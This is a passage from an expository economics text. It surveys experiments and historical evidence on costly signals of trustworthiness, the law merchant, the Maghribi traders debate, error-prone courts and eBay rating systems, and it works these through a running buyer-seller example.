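Bolle and Kaehler (2007), in *Introducing a Signaling Institution*, tested these predictions in the laboratory. They assigned types through payoffs, so that honest second movers earned more by honoring trust and dishonest ones earned more by abusing it. First movers knew only the share of each type. That share made trusting a stranger unprofitable on average in one condition and profitable in the other.

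In Bolle and Kaehler's game, the second mover could give the first mover a gift before she decided whether to trust him. The gift cost so much that a dishonest player would lose by giving it even if it won her trust, while an honest player would still gain. This is possible only because the game made trust worth more to honest players than to dishonest ones, whereas in a single sale in the running example it is worth more to dishonest sellers. In theory, when honest players are scarce, only they should give gifts, and first movers should trust only those who give. When honest players are common, nobody should need to give a gift.

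Behavior came fairly close to this. When honest players were scarcer, a larger share of them gave gifts. When they were scarce, justified trust could become widespread only with gifts. When honest players were common, gifts slightly lowered total earnings, partly because they cost money and partly because first movers distrusted honest players who had not given one. Gifts changed how earnings were divided far more than they changed the total.

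### The cards in Oxford

In Bolle and Kaehler's experiment, an honest player had an immediate reason to honor trust. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) tested Posner's version, in which sellers differ only in how many sales they can expect. The participants were 172 students and university employees at Oxford, half playing buyers and half playing sellers.

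In each sale, both sides got 5 if the buyer refused and 10 if she paid and the seller delivered. If he cheated, he got 20 and she lost 10. An interaction lasted one sale with a short-term seller and an average of three with a long-term one, unless the buyer refused or the seller cheated, which ended it at once. Being trusted was worth 15 to a short-term seller (20 from cheating instead of 5) and 25 to a long-term one (an average of 30 from delivering instead of 5).

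In part of each session, sellers could send the buyer one of eleven cards, priced from 0 to 20. The buyer saw the price, and the seller lost the money whatever she did. Only long-term sellers could profit from sending a card that cost more than 15. Buyers knew the share of long-term sellers, which was 25 per cent in some sessions and 50 in others. With these payoffs, a buyer should pay a stranger if the share is above 37.5 per cent, so the cards should have made trade possible at 25 per cent and been unnecessary at 50.

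| | 25% long-term, no cards | 25% long-term, cards | 50% long-term, no cards | 50% long-term, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid | 36% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Average spent on a card by long-term sellers | none | 5.78 | none | 3.72 |
| Average spent on a card by short-term sellers | none | 2.05 | none | 2.47 |
| Average buyer's earnings | 4.95 | 5.48 | 8.38 | 8.14 |
| Average seller's earnings | 11.23 | 8.03 | 18.23 | 12.08 |

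The individual parts of the mechanism worked. Long-term sellers spent more on cards than short-term sellers did, and the difference was larger when they were scarce. Buyers were more likely to pay a seller with a more expensive card. Long-term sellers delivered in 82 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for short-term sellers.

Yet the cards did not raise trust. When 25 per cent of sellers were long-term, about the same share of buyers paid with cards as without. When 50 per cent were, the share fell from 67 per cent without cards to 50 per cent with them. This happened because a seller who sent a cheap card was less likely to be paid than a seller in sessions without cards. According to Przepiorka and Diekmann's estimates, a seller who sent a free card in the 25 per cent sessions had a 24 per cent chance of being paid, compared with 36 per cent when cards did not exist.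 He had to spend about 4 on a card to get back to 36 per cent. In the 50 per cent sessions, a free card cut his chance from 67 to 40 per cent, and he had to spend about 8 to get back to 67.

Combined earnings therefore fell in both conditions. Przepiorka and Diekmann summarize the result as a small gain for buyers and a large loss for sellers, although by their figures the average buyer also lost a little in the 50 per cent sessions. They calculated the figures for sellers by assuming that every short-term seller cheated and every long-term one delivered. At the delivery rates they observed, the average buyer and seller together lost about 2.3 in the 25 per cent sessions and 5.8 in the 50 per cent sessions.

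The loss had different causes in the two conditions. In the 25 per cent sessions, sellers spent an average of 3.0 on cards, more than the whole loss, so the total would have risen slightly if that money had gone to the buyers and nobody had behaved differently. The cards directed buyers towards better sellers, since 34 per cent of first purchases went to long-term sellers instead of 23 per cent. In the 50 per cent sessions, cards cost 3.1 and the rest of the loss came from sales that no longer took place.

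### Why the cards did not raise trust

Przepiorka and Diekmann's explanation is that too many short-term sellers were honest. A third or more of them delivered although they would never meet the buyer again, close to the 37 per cent who were willing to deliver in Bolton and colleagues' classroom experiment. In the 25 per cent sessions, buyers who paid without the help of cards earned 4.87 on average, almost the same as the 5 they got by refusing, although these sessions were meant to be a market in which nobody would pay a stranger. If every short-term seller had cheated, those buyers would have lost about 1.4. There was therefore little lost trade for the cards to restore.

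One experiment supports this explanation. Buyers knew they were facing simulated sellers, programmed so that short-term sellers always cheated, long-term sellers always delivered, and the price of a card roughly indicated the seller's type. The buyers took time to learn, but their behavior ended up close to the theoretical prediction, and the cards raised trust. The simulation removed the honest short-term sellers, but it also made the cards reliable and gave buyers many rounds to learn, so the experiment does not show which of these changes mattered.

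Other results fit the explanation less well. Experiments in Zurich and Nizhny Novgorod also failed to find that cards raised trust. One experiment in Przepiórka (2009), *Reputation and Signals of Trustworthiness in Social Interactions*, had a lower share of long-term sellers than before and gave buyers more interactions. This should have made refusing strangers more clearly the right choice and left more trade for the cards to restore, but the outcome was the same. Wittgrebe, in *Signaling im Labor*, repeated the experiment with 80 students in Leipzig and again found that buyers trusted more expensive cards more but did not trust more overall. Wittgrebe suggests that people have a basic level of trust that the theory cannot explain. However, only two of the eight Leipzig sessions had no cards, so the baseline for overall trust comes from about ten buyers.

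A further reason is that buyers responded too weakly to the cards. In a separating equilibrium, a seller's chance of being paid jumps from zero to certainty once he spends more than 15. In the 25 per cent sessions, by Przepiorka and Diekmann's estimates, a card costing 16 raised it only from 24 to 71 per cent. That increase was worth about 12 to a long-term seller, less than the card cost him. The same calculation shows a loss at every price in both conditions. Long-term sellers therefore had no financial reason to buy a convincing card. Most bought cheap ones, which short-term sellers could also afford, so buyers were right not to trust the cards very much.

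### Small gifts between strangers

In many societies, people have opened a deal with an object of little value. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss described the gloves, coins and pins that served as pledges in Germanic law. Danese and Mittone (2022), in *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts*, tested in the laboratory whether such tokens work. At the University of Trento, 120 students played 20 rounds of an investment game, in which the experimenters doubled whatever the first mover sent. In some groups, the second mover could first send an eraser, a pencil sharpener, a sweet, a rubber band or a Monopoly banknote. Some students kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners every round.

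Second movers sent a token at least 70 per cent of the time. Among strangers, first movers sent about 1.2 more of their 10 points to someone who had given one. But second movers who gave a token returned no more than those who did not, and in about a third of cases among strangers the token seemed to be bait. First movers who changed partners got back less than they had sent, and their trust declined over the rounds. As with the cards in Oxford, giving a token helped second movers and not giving one counted against them, and allowing tokens did not raise trust overall.

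The tokens carried no information because they did not meet Spence's condition. An eraser costs a cheat no more than it costs an honest person, and strangers had no future together that could make it worth more to the honest one. Having to buy the token adds the same cost for both types. In a further group of 24 students who had to buy their tokens, spending €3.60 on average, the amounts sent and returned did not differ significantly from those of strangers whose tokens had been free.

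Staying with the same partner raised the amount sent by 4.6 points, three and a half times the effect of a token. Partners trusted each other about equally with or without tokens, so a pledge adds little when people can observe each other's conduct.

Free messages can sometimes replace costly signals. Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros (2019), in *Communication without cheap cheap talk*, compared a game without messages, one with free messages and one in which sending a message cost money. Some players always did better by defecting, and others wanted to cooperate if their partner did. About half of the defectors did not copy the cooperators' free messages, apparently because they disliked lying. Cooperators earned the most when messages were free. As with the volunteered promises on the Dutch television show, this advantage lasts only while enough cheats are reluctant to lie.

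### Letting the seller choose the test

A seller can also show that he is trustworthy by agreeing to a test that could expose him. In *Design Your Trustworthiness* (Geng and Guan, 2020), second movers designed the information that first movers saw about them. Both players started with 10 tokens. The second mover chose the probability that a joint investment would follow a fair plan, which gave each player 15, rather than a selfish plan, which gave him 22 and the first mover 8. The first mover then decided whether to invest. In one game she learned nothing before deciding.

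In the other game, the first mover also saw a ball that was either black or white. The second mover had chosen how likely the ball was to be black under each plan, and she knew both probabilities. If black stands for a good signal, these probabilities are the a and b of a noisy signal, except that the second mover, whose trustworthiness is in doubt, sets them himself.

The second mover's choice of ball costs him no money, but it changes what he gains by being selfish. Suppose the first mover invests only after a black ball. The fair plan then brings the second mover an extra 5 with probability a, and the selfish plan brings him an extra 12 with probability b. The fair plan earns him more on average if a/b is above 12/5, or 2.4. This condition has the same form as the seller's test in the running example, where a/b must exceed 35/15. By choosing an informative ball, the second mover gives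 himself a reason to be fair, and the first mover can see this.

In theory, without the ball, no second mover should choose the fair plan and no first mover should invest. With the ball, second movers should choose informative designs and be fair at least some of the time. In the experiment, the ball raised the average probability of the fair plan from 0.23 to 0.44 and the share of first movers' decisions to invest from 34 to 47 per cent. Each investment turned 20 tokens into 30 under either plan, so the additional investments raised total earnings without anyone having to burn money.

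The effect was smaller than the theory predicts. Second movers chose the most informative ball 26 per cent of the time and the least informative one 28 per cent. An uninformative ball should have made first movers suspicious, because a second mover who planned to be fair had good reason to prove it. But many first movers drew conclusions from the ball's color and not from their partner's choice to make the color uninformative. An opportunist can therefore gain by offering evidence that looks informative but reveals nothing.

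The design does not transfer directly to the running example. Second movers chose their plan before the first mover invested, so the ball could depend on it. The seller decides whether to ship only after the buyer has paid, which is too late for a test to inform her decision. For a test to work, he would have to hand the item to someone else before she paid. First movers also risked only 2 tokens, so investing was worthwhile if the fair plan was at least 29 per cent likely. Finally, the experimenters drew the ball honestly, whereas a market needs a tester whom buyers trust.

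### Where a signal is worth its price

The experiments imply that costly signals help in fewer markets than the theory with only selfish sellers predicts. Suppose again that customers return, so that a long-term seller is worth 45 to a buyer, but that 37 per cent of short-term sellers also deliver. Paying a short-term seller then loses the buyer 16.5 on average instead of 35. She will pay a stranger if more than 27 per cent of sellers are long-term, compared with 44 per cent when all short-term sellers cheat. Between 27 and 44 per cent, a signal would raise earnings if all sellers were selfish, but here it would reduce them. Conscientious short-term sellers would also lose their sales, because they could not afford the signal.

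Returning customers reduce the need for a signal because each gains from several sales if a new seller turns out well. A customer who buys only once gains 15 at most. With 37 per cent of short-term sellers delivering, she pays a stranger only if more than 52 per cent of sellers are long-term. Even if most of a seller's later buyers would see his record and trust him, his first buyer has no record to check.

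A signal that all buyers can see is most valuable there. A seller who expects ten sales to ten different customers could spend 36 once, which a short-term cheat would not do, and keep 114 of the 150 he gains. His customers would gain another 150. If fewer than half of all sellers are long-term and nobody signals, no buyer makes the first purchase and this combined gain of 300 is lost. Przepiorka and Diekmann's buyers and sellers met in private, one pair at a time, so each card could persuade only one buyer, and it remained an open question whether cards that many buyers see would raise combined earnings.

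## Merchant associations and courts that judge with error

Many economists doubt that buyers can protect themselves with records and signals alone once a market is too large for gossip to spread through it. Someone then has to collect complaints, check them and punish cheats, and no single trader gains enough from this work to do it for everyone. On this view, trade among strangers needs a third party, such as a guild or a court. Economists and historians disagree about how much coercive power the third party needs and how its mistakes affect honest sellers.

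### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

Medieval merchants traded over long distances, where no state could enforce their contracts. They took their disputes to judges, often merchants themselves, who applied a body of custom known as the law merchant. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how such a judge could be useful if a cheat could leave town.

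In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see how others have behaved, so without a judge everyone cheats. The judge's only record is a list of traders who have failed to pay a judgment against them. Either trader can cheat the other, but the argument also applies to the running example, where only the seller can cheat.

Suppose the buyer and seller each pay 2 before a sale to have the judge check the list. Each gains 13 from an honest sale instead of 15. A cheated buyer can complain at a cost of 5, and the judge, who never errs, awards her damages of just over 20. Nobody can force the seller to pay the damages. The system works only if each step is worth its cost to the person who takes it. This is easiest to check from the last step backward.

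1. **Paying the damages.** A seller who pays loses 20 but goes on earning 13 from each later sale. One who refuses stays on the list and never sells again. He pays if 13δ/(1 − δ) is at least 20, that is, if his discount factor δ is at least 0.61.
2. **Complaining.** The buyer has already lost her money, but a complaint costs her 5 and brings in 20. If it cost more than the damages, she would let the matter drop and the judge would never hear of it.
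3. **Delivering.** Cheating gains the seller 20 and costs him slightly more than that in damages, so he ships.
4. **Checking the list.** The judge hears complaints only from buyers who checked, so a seller can safely cheat one who did not. She pays 2 to protect a gain of 15.
5. **Refusing sellers on the list.** A listed seller has no future sales to lose and would cheat, so the buyer refuses him for her own sake.

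A buyer who checks sellers helps to deter cheating against everyone else, and with only a plain record she might prefer to leave that expense to others. The fourth step gives her a reason of her own to check, because the judge hears complaints only from buyers who have done so.

The seller needs a discount factor of 0.61, compared with 0.57 when every buyer sees a free and accurate record. Costs that arise only after cheating can raise the requirement further. If a complaint cost the buyer 15 and half of any payment were lost in transfer, because the parties lived far apart or the seller's wealth was in land, the seller would have to pay 30 in damages to cover the buyer's cost. He would pay only if his discount factor were at least 0.70. In the most demanding case that Milgrom and colleagues calculate, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade and a complaint costs three times the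 profit on a sale, yet a discount factor of 0.9 is enough.

When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains or pays damages, and the only cost is the 2 that each side spends on checking. The buyer and seller each end with 48 instead of 50. A state that could seize a cheat's property would save them that cost. Milgrom and colleagues therefore argue that state courts mattered because they made enforcement cheaper, not because they made it possible.

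The judge may also be dishonest. Suppose he threatens to put an innocent seller on the list unless the seller bribes him, and everyone expects a seller who has paid once to face the same demand before every later sale. A seller who pays has no future profits to protect, so his best plan is to cheat the present buyer and disappear, for a gain of at most 33. If he refuses, he loses this sale but keeps 13 from each later one. He refuses if his discount factor is at least 0.72, so the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses his fee. Milgrom and colleagues leave a harder case unsolved, in which a cheat pays the judge to hide a genuine unpaid judgment and the two share the proceeds of the next fraud.

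### The courts at the Champagne fairs

The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries, partly inspired Milgrom and colleagues. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, object that the judges there were public officials with the power to use force. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had appointed special fair-wardens by the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison debtors. Town and church courts competed for the same cases, which gave each a reason to judge foreigners fairly. In 1278, for example, a Florentine merchant went before the mayor's court in Provins to record that he had received payment of a debt from the fairs.

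This evidence weighs heavily against the model as a history of the fairs, and Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. It weighs less against the model's logic, because the counts' power ended at their borders. When kidnappers from Piacenza seized Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. He had courts and prisons at home, but beyond his own territory he relied on the same sanction as the judge in the model, exclusion from future trade.

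### The Maghribi traders

A merchant association may not need judges if its members share news well enough. The economist Avner Greif argued this in 1989 and 1993 using the example of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who were supposed to sell them and send back the proceeds. The merchant moves first, like the buyer in the running example, and the agent can keep the money.

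On Greif's account, the Maghribi traders formed a coalition in which an agent who cheated one member lost the business of the others. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why merchants whom the agent had not cheated would also refuse to hire him. If all members expect a known cheat to find no more work, he has less to lose than other agents, so he is more likely to cheat whoever hires him next. Each merchant is then better off hiring someone else, even if the cheat is no worse a person than other agents. If people expect only the victim to stop hiring him, the cheat still has future work to lose, so other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks this second case fits the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts.

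The evidence comes mostly from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012) that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In their view, the traders had a looser network of trusted associates without fixed membership, and combined reputation with legal action much as European merchants did.

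Much of the argument depends on a few letters. Around the middle of the century, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote that people accused him of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money and that a business friend was ashamed to receive his letters. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the accusation came up in a court, so the punishment was not purely informal. Greif answers that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which means any place where people gather and is not the term for a court of law. In another letter, Abūn complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

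The second case involves a real court. Around 1040, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the debtors' hostility to the arrival of a power of attorney in a separate matter and see a legal system at work. Greif replies that the papers all concern the same dispute, and that Ya'qūb had appealed to the court several times without result. Ya'qūb finally threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct. The head of the North African community consoled Yaḥyā by recalling that Ya'qūb had made such accusations before. Because accusers also had reputations, merchants had some protection against false complaints.

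Greif also counts cases, and finds that at most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection are court papers from trade disputes. Across all his sources, he finds six legal disputes between merchants and agents and 13 cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, even though a trader hired agents throughout his life and could leave only one estate. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the Geniza is a biased sample, because people had a religious reason to deposit papers in Hebrew script but not the Arabic records of Muslim courts. Greif answers that many Arabic legal papers about debts, houses and marriages survived there, but none from a dispute between Maghribi merchants and their agents.

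Counting lawsuits cannot settle the question, as Greif says, because courts hear few cases both when nobody fears them and when everybody does. His comparisons with Genoa are more informative. About 15 per cent of the text of the merchants' letters discusses how other traders behaved, whereas a large archive of sixteenth-century Genoese letters contains none that discloses the details of a deal to outsiders. Muslims made up no more than 2 per cent of the Maghribis' known agents and partners, but outsiders handled at least 18 per cent of the money Genoese merchants sent abroad between 1155 and 1164. A preference for insiders could also come from shared language and family ties, so these figures are stronger evidence that news travelled through a network than that a coalition always shut out cheats.

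The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics in 2008 called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcement, but by 2012 they treated it as a last resort. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, settled accounts and made cheating public. Goldberg's (2012) book on the Geniza merchants describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms. For *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) reread more than 200 of the merchants' letters and found clusters of traders linked by a few well-connected people. Such a network could spread news well enough to support trade with little or no help from public courts, even without the closed membership that Edwards and Ogilvie dispute.

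### Courts that make mistakes

The judge in the law merchant model always finds out the truth, but real judges have to decide between a buyer who says that the parcel never came and a seller who says that he sent it. Suppose that every sale comes before a court that convicts a cheat with probability 0.6 and an honest seller with probability 0.1. If the fine is F, a seller who delivers ends with 50 − 0.1F on average and one who cheats with 70 − 0.6F. Delivery pays if

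F > 20/(0.6 − 0.1) = 40.

With a perfect court, a fine of just over 20 would be enough. At a fine of 40, honest sellers lose 4 per sale to wrongful convictions.

A larger fine can make up for a less accurate court, but only to a point. A seller who has 70 cannot pay more than 70, so the probabilities of convicting a cheat and convicting an honest seller must differ by at least 0.29. The fine must also leave honest sellers some of their gain of 15. If the court convicts half of all cheats and a quarter of honest sellers, the fine would have to exceed 80. Wrongful convictions would then cost an honest seller at least 20 per sale, and he would stop selling. In general, a fine can make delivery pay without driving honest sellers away only if the court convicts cheats more than 7/3 times as often as honest sellers. A noisy signal must reach the same ratio before honesty pays, because a sale is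 worth 35 to a cheat and only 15 to an honest seller.

Judges who are no more honest than the traders make the court's errors worse, by an amount that depends on how they misjudge. Suppose that only 60 per cent of judges look at the evidence. If the others are lazy or lenient and acquit everybody, the court convicts 36 per cent of cheats and 6 per cent of honest sellers. A fine just above 67 then deters cheating and costs an honest seller only about 4 per sale. If the others are extortionate and convict half of the sellers regardless of guilt, perhaps those who did not pay them, the figures are 56 and 26 per cent. Cheats are then convicted only 2.15 times as often as honest sellers, so no fine can deter cheating without making trade unprofitable for honest sellers.

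Traders may still act more honestly as judges than they do in trade. An opportunist cheats a buyer because he gains 20. If he judges a dispute between two strangers and nobody bribes him, he gains nothing by deciding wrongly, so even a slight preference for fairness is enough to make him decide correctly. The case for using ordinary people as judges therefore depends on making sure they gain nothing from the verdict.

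Letting buyers decide whether to complain also prevents many errors. Suppose the seller pays the 40 to the buyer as damages. A cheated buyer who complains wins 24 on average, and a dishonest buyer who has received the item wins 4. If complaining costs 10, only the cheated buyer does it, so a complaint signals a true grievance. Honest sellers then never go to court and keep their full 50, while a seller who cheats ends with 46. A cost of 15 would work even for the court whose judges convict at random, where a true complaint wins 22.4 on average and a false one 10.4. If complaining cost more than a cheated buyer could expect to win, as it does for most people who lose 35 to a stranger online, nobody would complain and sellers could cheat safely.

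### Whether courts preserve honest sellers or make them needless

If a court makes delivery more profitable than cheating, opportunists deliver too, and honest sellers no longer earn less than opportunists. Economists who study how earnings change the mix of types have asked what then happens to the share of honest sellers. Steffen Huck added courts to such a model in 1998, and Geoffrey Brennan, Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt did so in 2003.

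In the running example, suppose that a court makes a cheat refund the buyer's 35 with some probability and never acts against an honest seller. If that probability is above 4/7, opportunists deliver. Both types then earn 50, so neither has an advantage. The share of honest sellers may drift, and nobody will notice until the court closes, because both types deliver while it is open.

A court that succeeds half of the time does not deter opportunists, who still make 52.5 on average by cheating. But it cuts a cheated buyer's average loss from 35 to 17.5, so she will buy from an unknown seller if at least 54 per cent of sellers are honest, down from 70 per cent. Trade therefore resumes in a market with 60 per cent honest sellers. The honest share still falls, but more slowly, because an opportunist now earns only 2.5 more per sale than an honest seller, down from 20.

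The results change if buyers also have the free 0.8/0.2 signal.

| Chance that a cheat must refund the buyer | Honest share above which buyers act on a good signal | Honest share at which the market settles | What opportunists do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | Cheat |
| 25% | 30% | 88% | Cheat |
| 50% | 23% | 82% | Cheat |
| 60% | Buyers need no signal | Any | Deliver |

A weak court helps a market with few honest sellers to get started, because buyers will risk buying sooner. Once honest sellers are common, the same court leads buyers to buy despite bad signals. Opportunists profit from these purchases, so more of them survive. When buyers get refunds for half of all frauds, buyers in the settled market end with 44.3 on average, slightly less than the 45.2 they would have without a court. Sellers gain 1.7, so the total is slightly higher before subtracting the cost of the court.

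In this kind of crowding out, enforcement reduces honesty by weakening the caution that made honesty profitable, and no one's feelings have to change. Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck made a similar argument in 2001 and tested it in the laboratory. Second movers kept their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. A half-effective court may therefore be a poor investment for a market that already works without courts, but it could be the quickest way to revive one that has collapsed.

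### Trust and enforcement in the laboratory

Even good enforcement may achieve little if buyers expect sellers to cheat. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, with 629 people in Zurich. In each of 15 periods, seven employers offered wages to ten workers, who then chose how hard to work. Effort cost a worker at most 15 and raised the employer's chance of earning 100 instead of 10. The employer saw only her own earnings, a noisy signal of effort. She corresponds to the buyer in the running example, and the worker, who can take the wage and do little, corresponds to the seller.

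The experiment had three main regimes. Under weak enforcement, employers could break their wage promises. Under medium enforcement, they had to pay what they had offered. Under strong enforcement, workers also kept the same identification number throughout, so an employer could return to those who had served her well. Before the experiment began, some employers saw real results from an earlier session in which workers had rewarded high wages with effort, and the others saw real results from a session in which workers had not. The workers knew nothing about these results, so any effect had to come through the employers' beliefs.

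| Enforcement | Effect of employers' higher trust on the gains from trade |
|---|---|
| Weak | None |
| Medium | Positive at first, then fading |
| Strong | Large and lasting, until shortly before the end |

Under weak enforcement, workers soon learned not to trust wage promises, and even those inclined to repay a good wage made little effort. Under medium enforcement, trusting employers paid more and got more effort, but too many workers accepted high wages and did little work, so high wages lost money on average and employers slowly stopped offering them. Under strong enforcement, employers could keep offering high wages to workers with good results and stop offering them to workers with poor results, which made high wages profitable.

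Distrustful employers in the strong regime could have done the same, but they offered low wages from the start. Workers responded with little effort, so the employers learned nothing that would have corrected their belief. Better enforcement therefore produced a large gain where trust was high and little or no gain where it was low. In a further treatment, employers could see the results of all workers, not just their own. Bartling and colleagues conclude from this treatment that strong enough enforcement can replace trust.

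None of these regimes punished a worker who shirked. They strengthened the employer's promise and her memory, so the experiment tests records more than courts. A buyer who pays first has already kept her side of the bargain, which puts the one-off sale in the medium regime. There, optimistic buyers buy heavily at first, then stop as their losses mount. The experiment therefore does not contradict Bohnet, Frey and Huck, who varied how likely a second mover was to suffer for breaking a contract.

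*The Causal Effect of Trust* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2004 experiment by Bohnet and Huck that tested whether a reputation system leaves people less honest once it is removed. Participants first played trust games in which second movers could build a reputation, then played games in which they could not. Second movers who had played under the reputation system were more trustworthy afterwards, although first movers did not trust them more. Trustworthiness then declined steadily, so the effect seems to have been temporary.

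## Ratings, certificates and guarantees in online markets

An online marketplace performs many of the same functions as the medieval judge. It keeps a record of past sales, and it may also display certificates and refund buyers whose parcels never arrive. The running example is a sale in such a market, and real marketplaces have produced data on millions of sales.

### What a good record is worth

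After each sale on eBay, the buyer could rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative. In the early 2000s eBay counted the users who had rated a seller positively, subtracted those who had rated him negatively, and displayed the result next to everything he offered. Such a score is a noisy signal. In data from one day in February 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaints, meaning neutral or negative ratings, received a complaint on 0.7 per cent of their sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with exactly one earlier complaint.

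Comparing the prices of sellers with high and low scores can mislead, because experienced sellers also write better descriptions and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by working with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000. The dealer sorted vintage postcards into 200 matched pairs of lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his established account and which under one of seven new accounts he also ran. Packaging, shipping and service were the same for both.

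The established name sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new names 56 per cent. Taking unsold lots into account, buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1 per cent more, though the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to about 19 per cent.

In the running example, a premium of 8.1 per cent of the price is 2.8. A seller gains 20 by cheating, so he would have to lose the premium on more than seven later sales before cheating left him worse off. The premium can therefore deter someone who sells every week, but not someone who sells only occasionally.

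In a smaller experiment with 35 pairs of lots, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings for items "not as described". To their surprise, buyers paid these sellers no less, perhaps because the complaints implied little extra risk. In the 1999 figures, even a seller with one complaint satisfied 97.5 per cent of his customers as far as the ratings show, and a buyer in the running example needs only 70 per cent. The extra risk would cost her about 0.9 on an item worth 50, which is too little to detect with 35 pairs.

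Larger sellers seem to lose more from a negative rating. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales grew by 5 per cent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. If both rates lasted four weeks, the seller's weekly sales would end up about 40 per cent lower than if they had kept growing. The rating may not have caused all of this fall, since a seller who is losing interest in the business may both list fewer items and serve customers worse.

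The rest of their findings fit the theory of repeated sales. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage, as one would expect if a seller who already has a negative rating has less reputation to protect. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the market, when they had few future sales to lose.

### Complaints that buyers never make

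About half of eBay's buyers left ratings in early data, and about 70 per cent did in 2006 and 2007. Economic theory predicts that few would, because rating a seller takes time and mainly helps other buyers. Resnick and colleagues compare the habit to saying thank you.

Missing ratings do little harm if a buyer's decision to report has nothing to do with how the sale went. If 70 per cent of buyers report whatever happened, honest sellers and opportunists both collect fewer good marks, in the same proportion, so a/b stays the same and a newcomer only needs longer to build a record. The harm comes when buyers stay silent because they are dissatisfied, which leaves a cheat with a clean record and so raises b.

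Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of sales. On eBay's American site, 75 per cent of buyers left ratings, and only 1.4 per cent of those ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, so about one sale in 100 produced a visible complaint. If the 21 per cent estimate applies, only about one dissatisfied buyer in 20 complained in public.

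Suppose that an opportunist cheats every customer, that one in 20 of them complains, and that honest sellers never receive a complaint. A clean record rewards honesty only if honest sellers are more than 2.33 times as likely as the opportunist to have one. His chance of a clean record must therefore fall below 43%, which takes 17 frauds. To deter a single fraud, a complaint would have to cost him 400 in future profits, which is what he earns from 27 honest sales. The one-in-20 complaint rate comes from sales of rare coins in 2002 and includes mild disappointments. People who receive nothing probably complain more often, so outright fraud should be easier to detect than in this example.

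Many dissatisfied eBay buyers stayed silent because they feared retaliation. Sellers could rate buyers too, and each side saw the other's rating immediately. Many buyers also sold on eBay, so a revenge rating could hurt their business. In the 700,000 sales that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analysed, the buyer and seller complained about each other in nearly 5,000. The seller's complaint came second in more than 85 per cent of these cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating within a day and a positive one after three days.

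One remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept ratings hidden for 21 days. Buyers there left ratings as often as elsewhere, and 18.7 per cent of their ratings were complaints. If 21 per cent of Brazilian buyers were dissatisfied, more than 60 per cent of those dissatisfied buyers complained, and a complaint would need to cost the seller only 32 to deter a fraud.

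That comparison may overstate the remedy's effect, because Brazilian sellers or the Brazilian post may simply have been worse. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, offers a cleaner test because it switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so people reciprocated ratings less. But the average rating barely changed, and programmers received fewer ratings.

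eBay chose a different remedy. In May 2007 it let buyers add anonymous ratings of one to five stars, and in May 2008 it barred sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the stars, whose rules did not change in 2008, to measure what the second reform did to sellers. They followed about 15,000 users over three years.

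Average scores rose by 0.058 stars from about 4.71. Sellers below the median gained 0.090, and the others gained 0.032. Some of that difference may be chance, since sellers with an unlucky run of ratings tend to recover anyway. Sellers did not leave the market any faster. Klein and colleagues conclude that the reform worked mainly by reducing moral hazard, because the worse sellers preferred to improve rather than leave.

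This result supports the theory of reputation over the idea that the share of honest sellers in a market is fixed. Many of the sellers who had disappointed buyers were capable of good service and provided more of it once buyers could complain safely. The gain is small on a five-star scale, but it is about a third of the usual spread between sellers, and the rule change cost eBay very little.

### Inflated scores, new names and bought ratings

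Ratings bunch near the top of the scale. In mid-2008 the average eBay seller had 4.71 stars, and only half a star separated the best 5 per cent from the worst 5 per cent. Buyers on Amazon's German site gave the top mark in 81.5 per cent of their ratings, although sellers there could not retaliate. Managers are similarly lenient when they assess employees.

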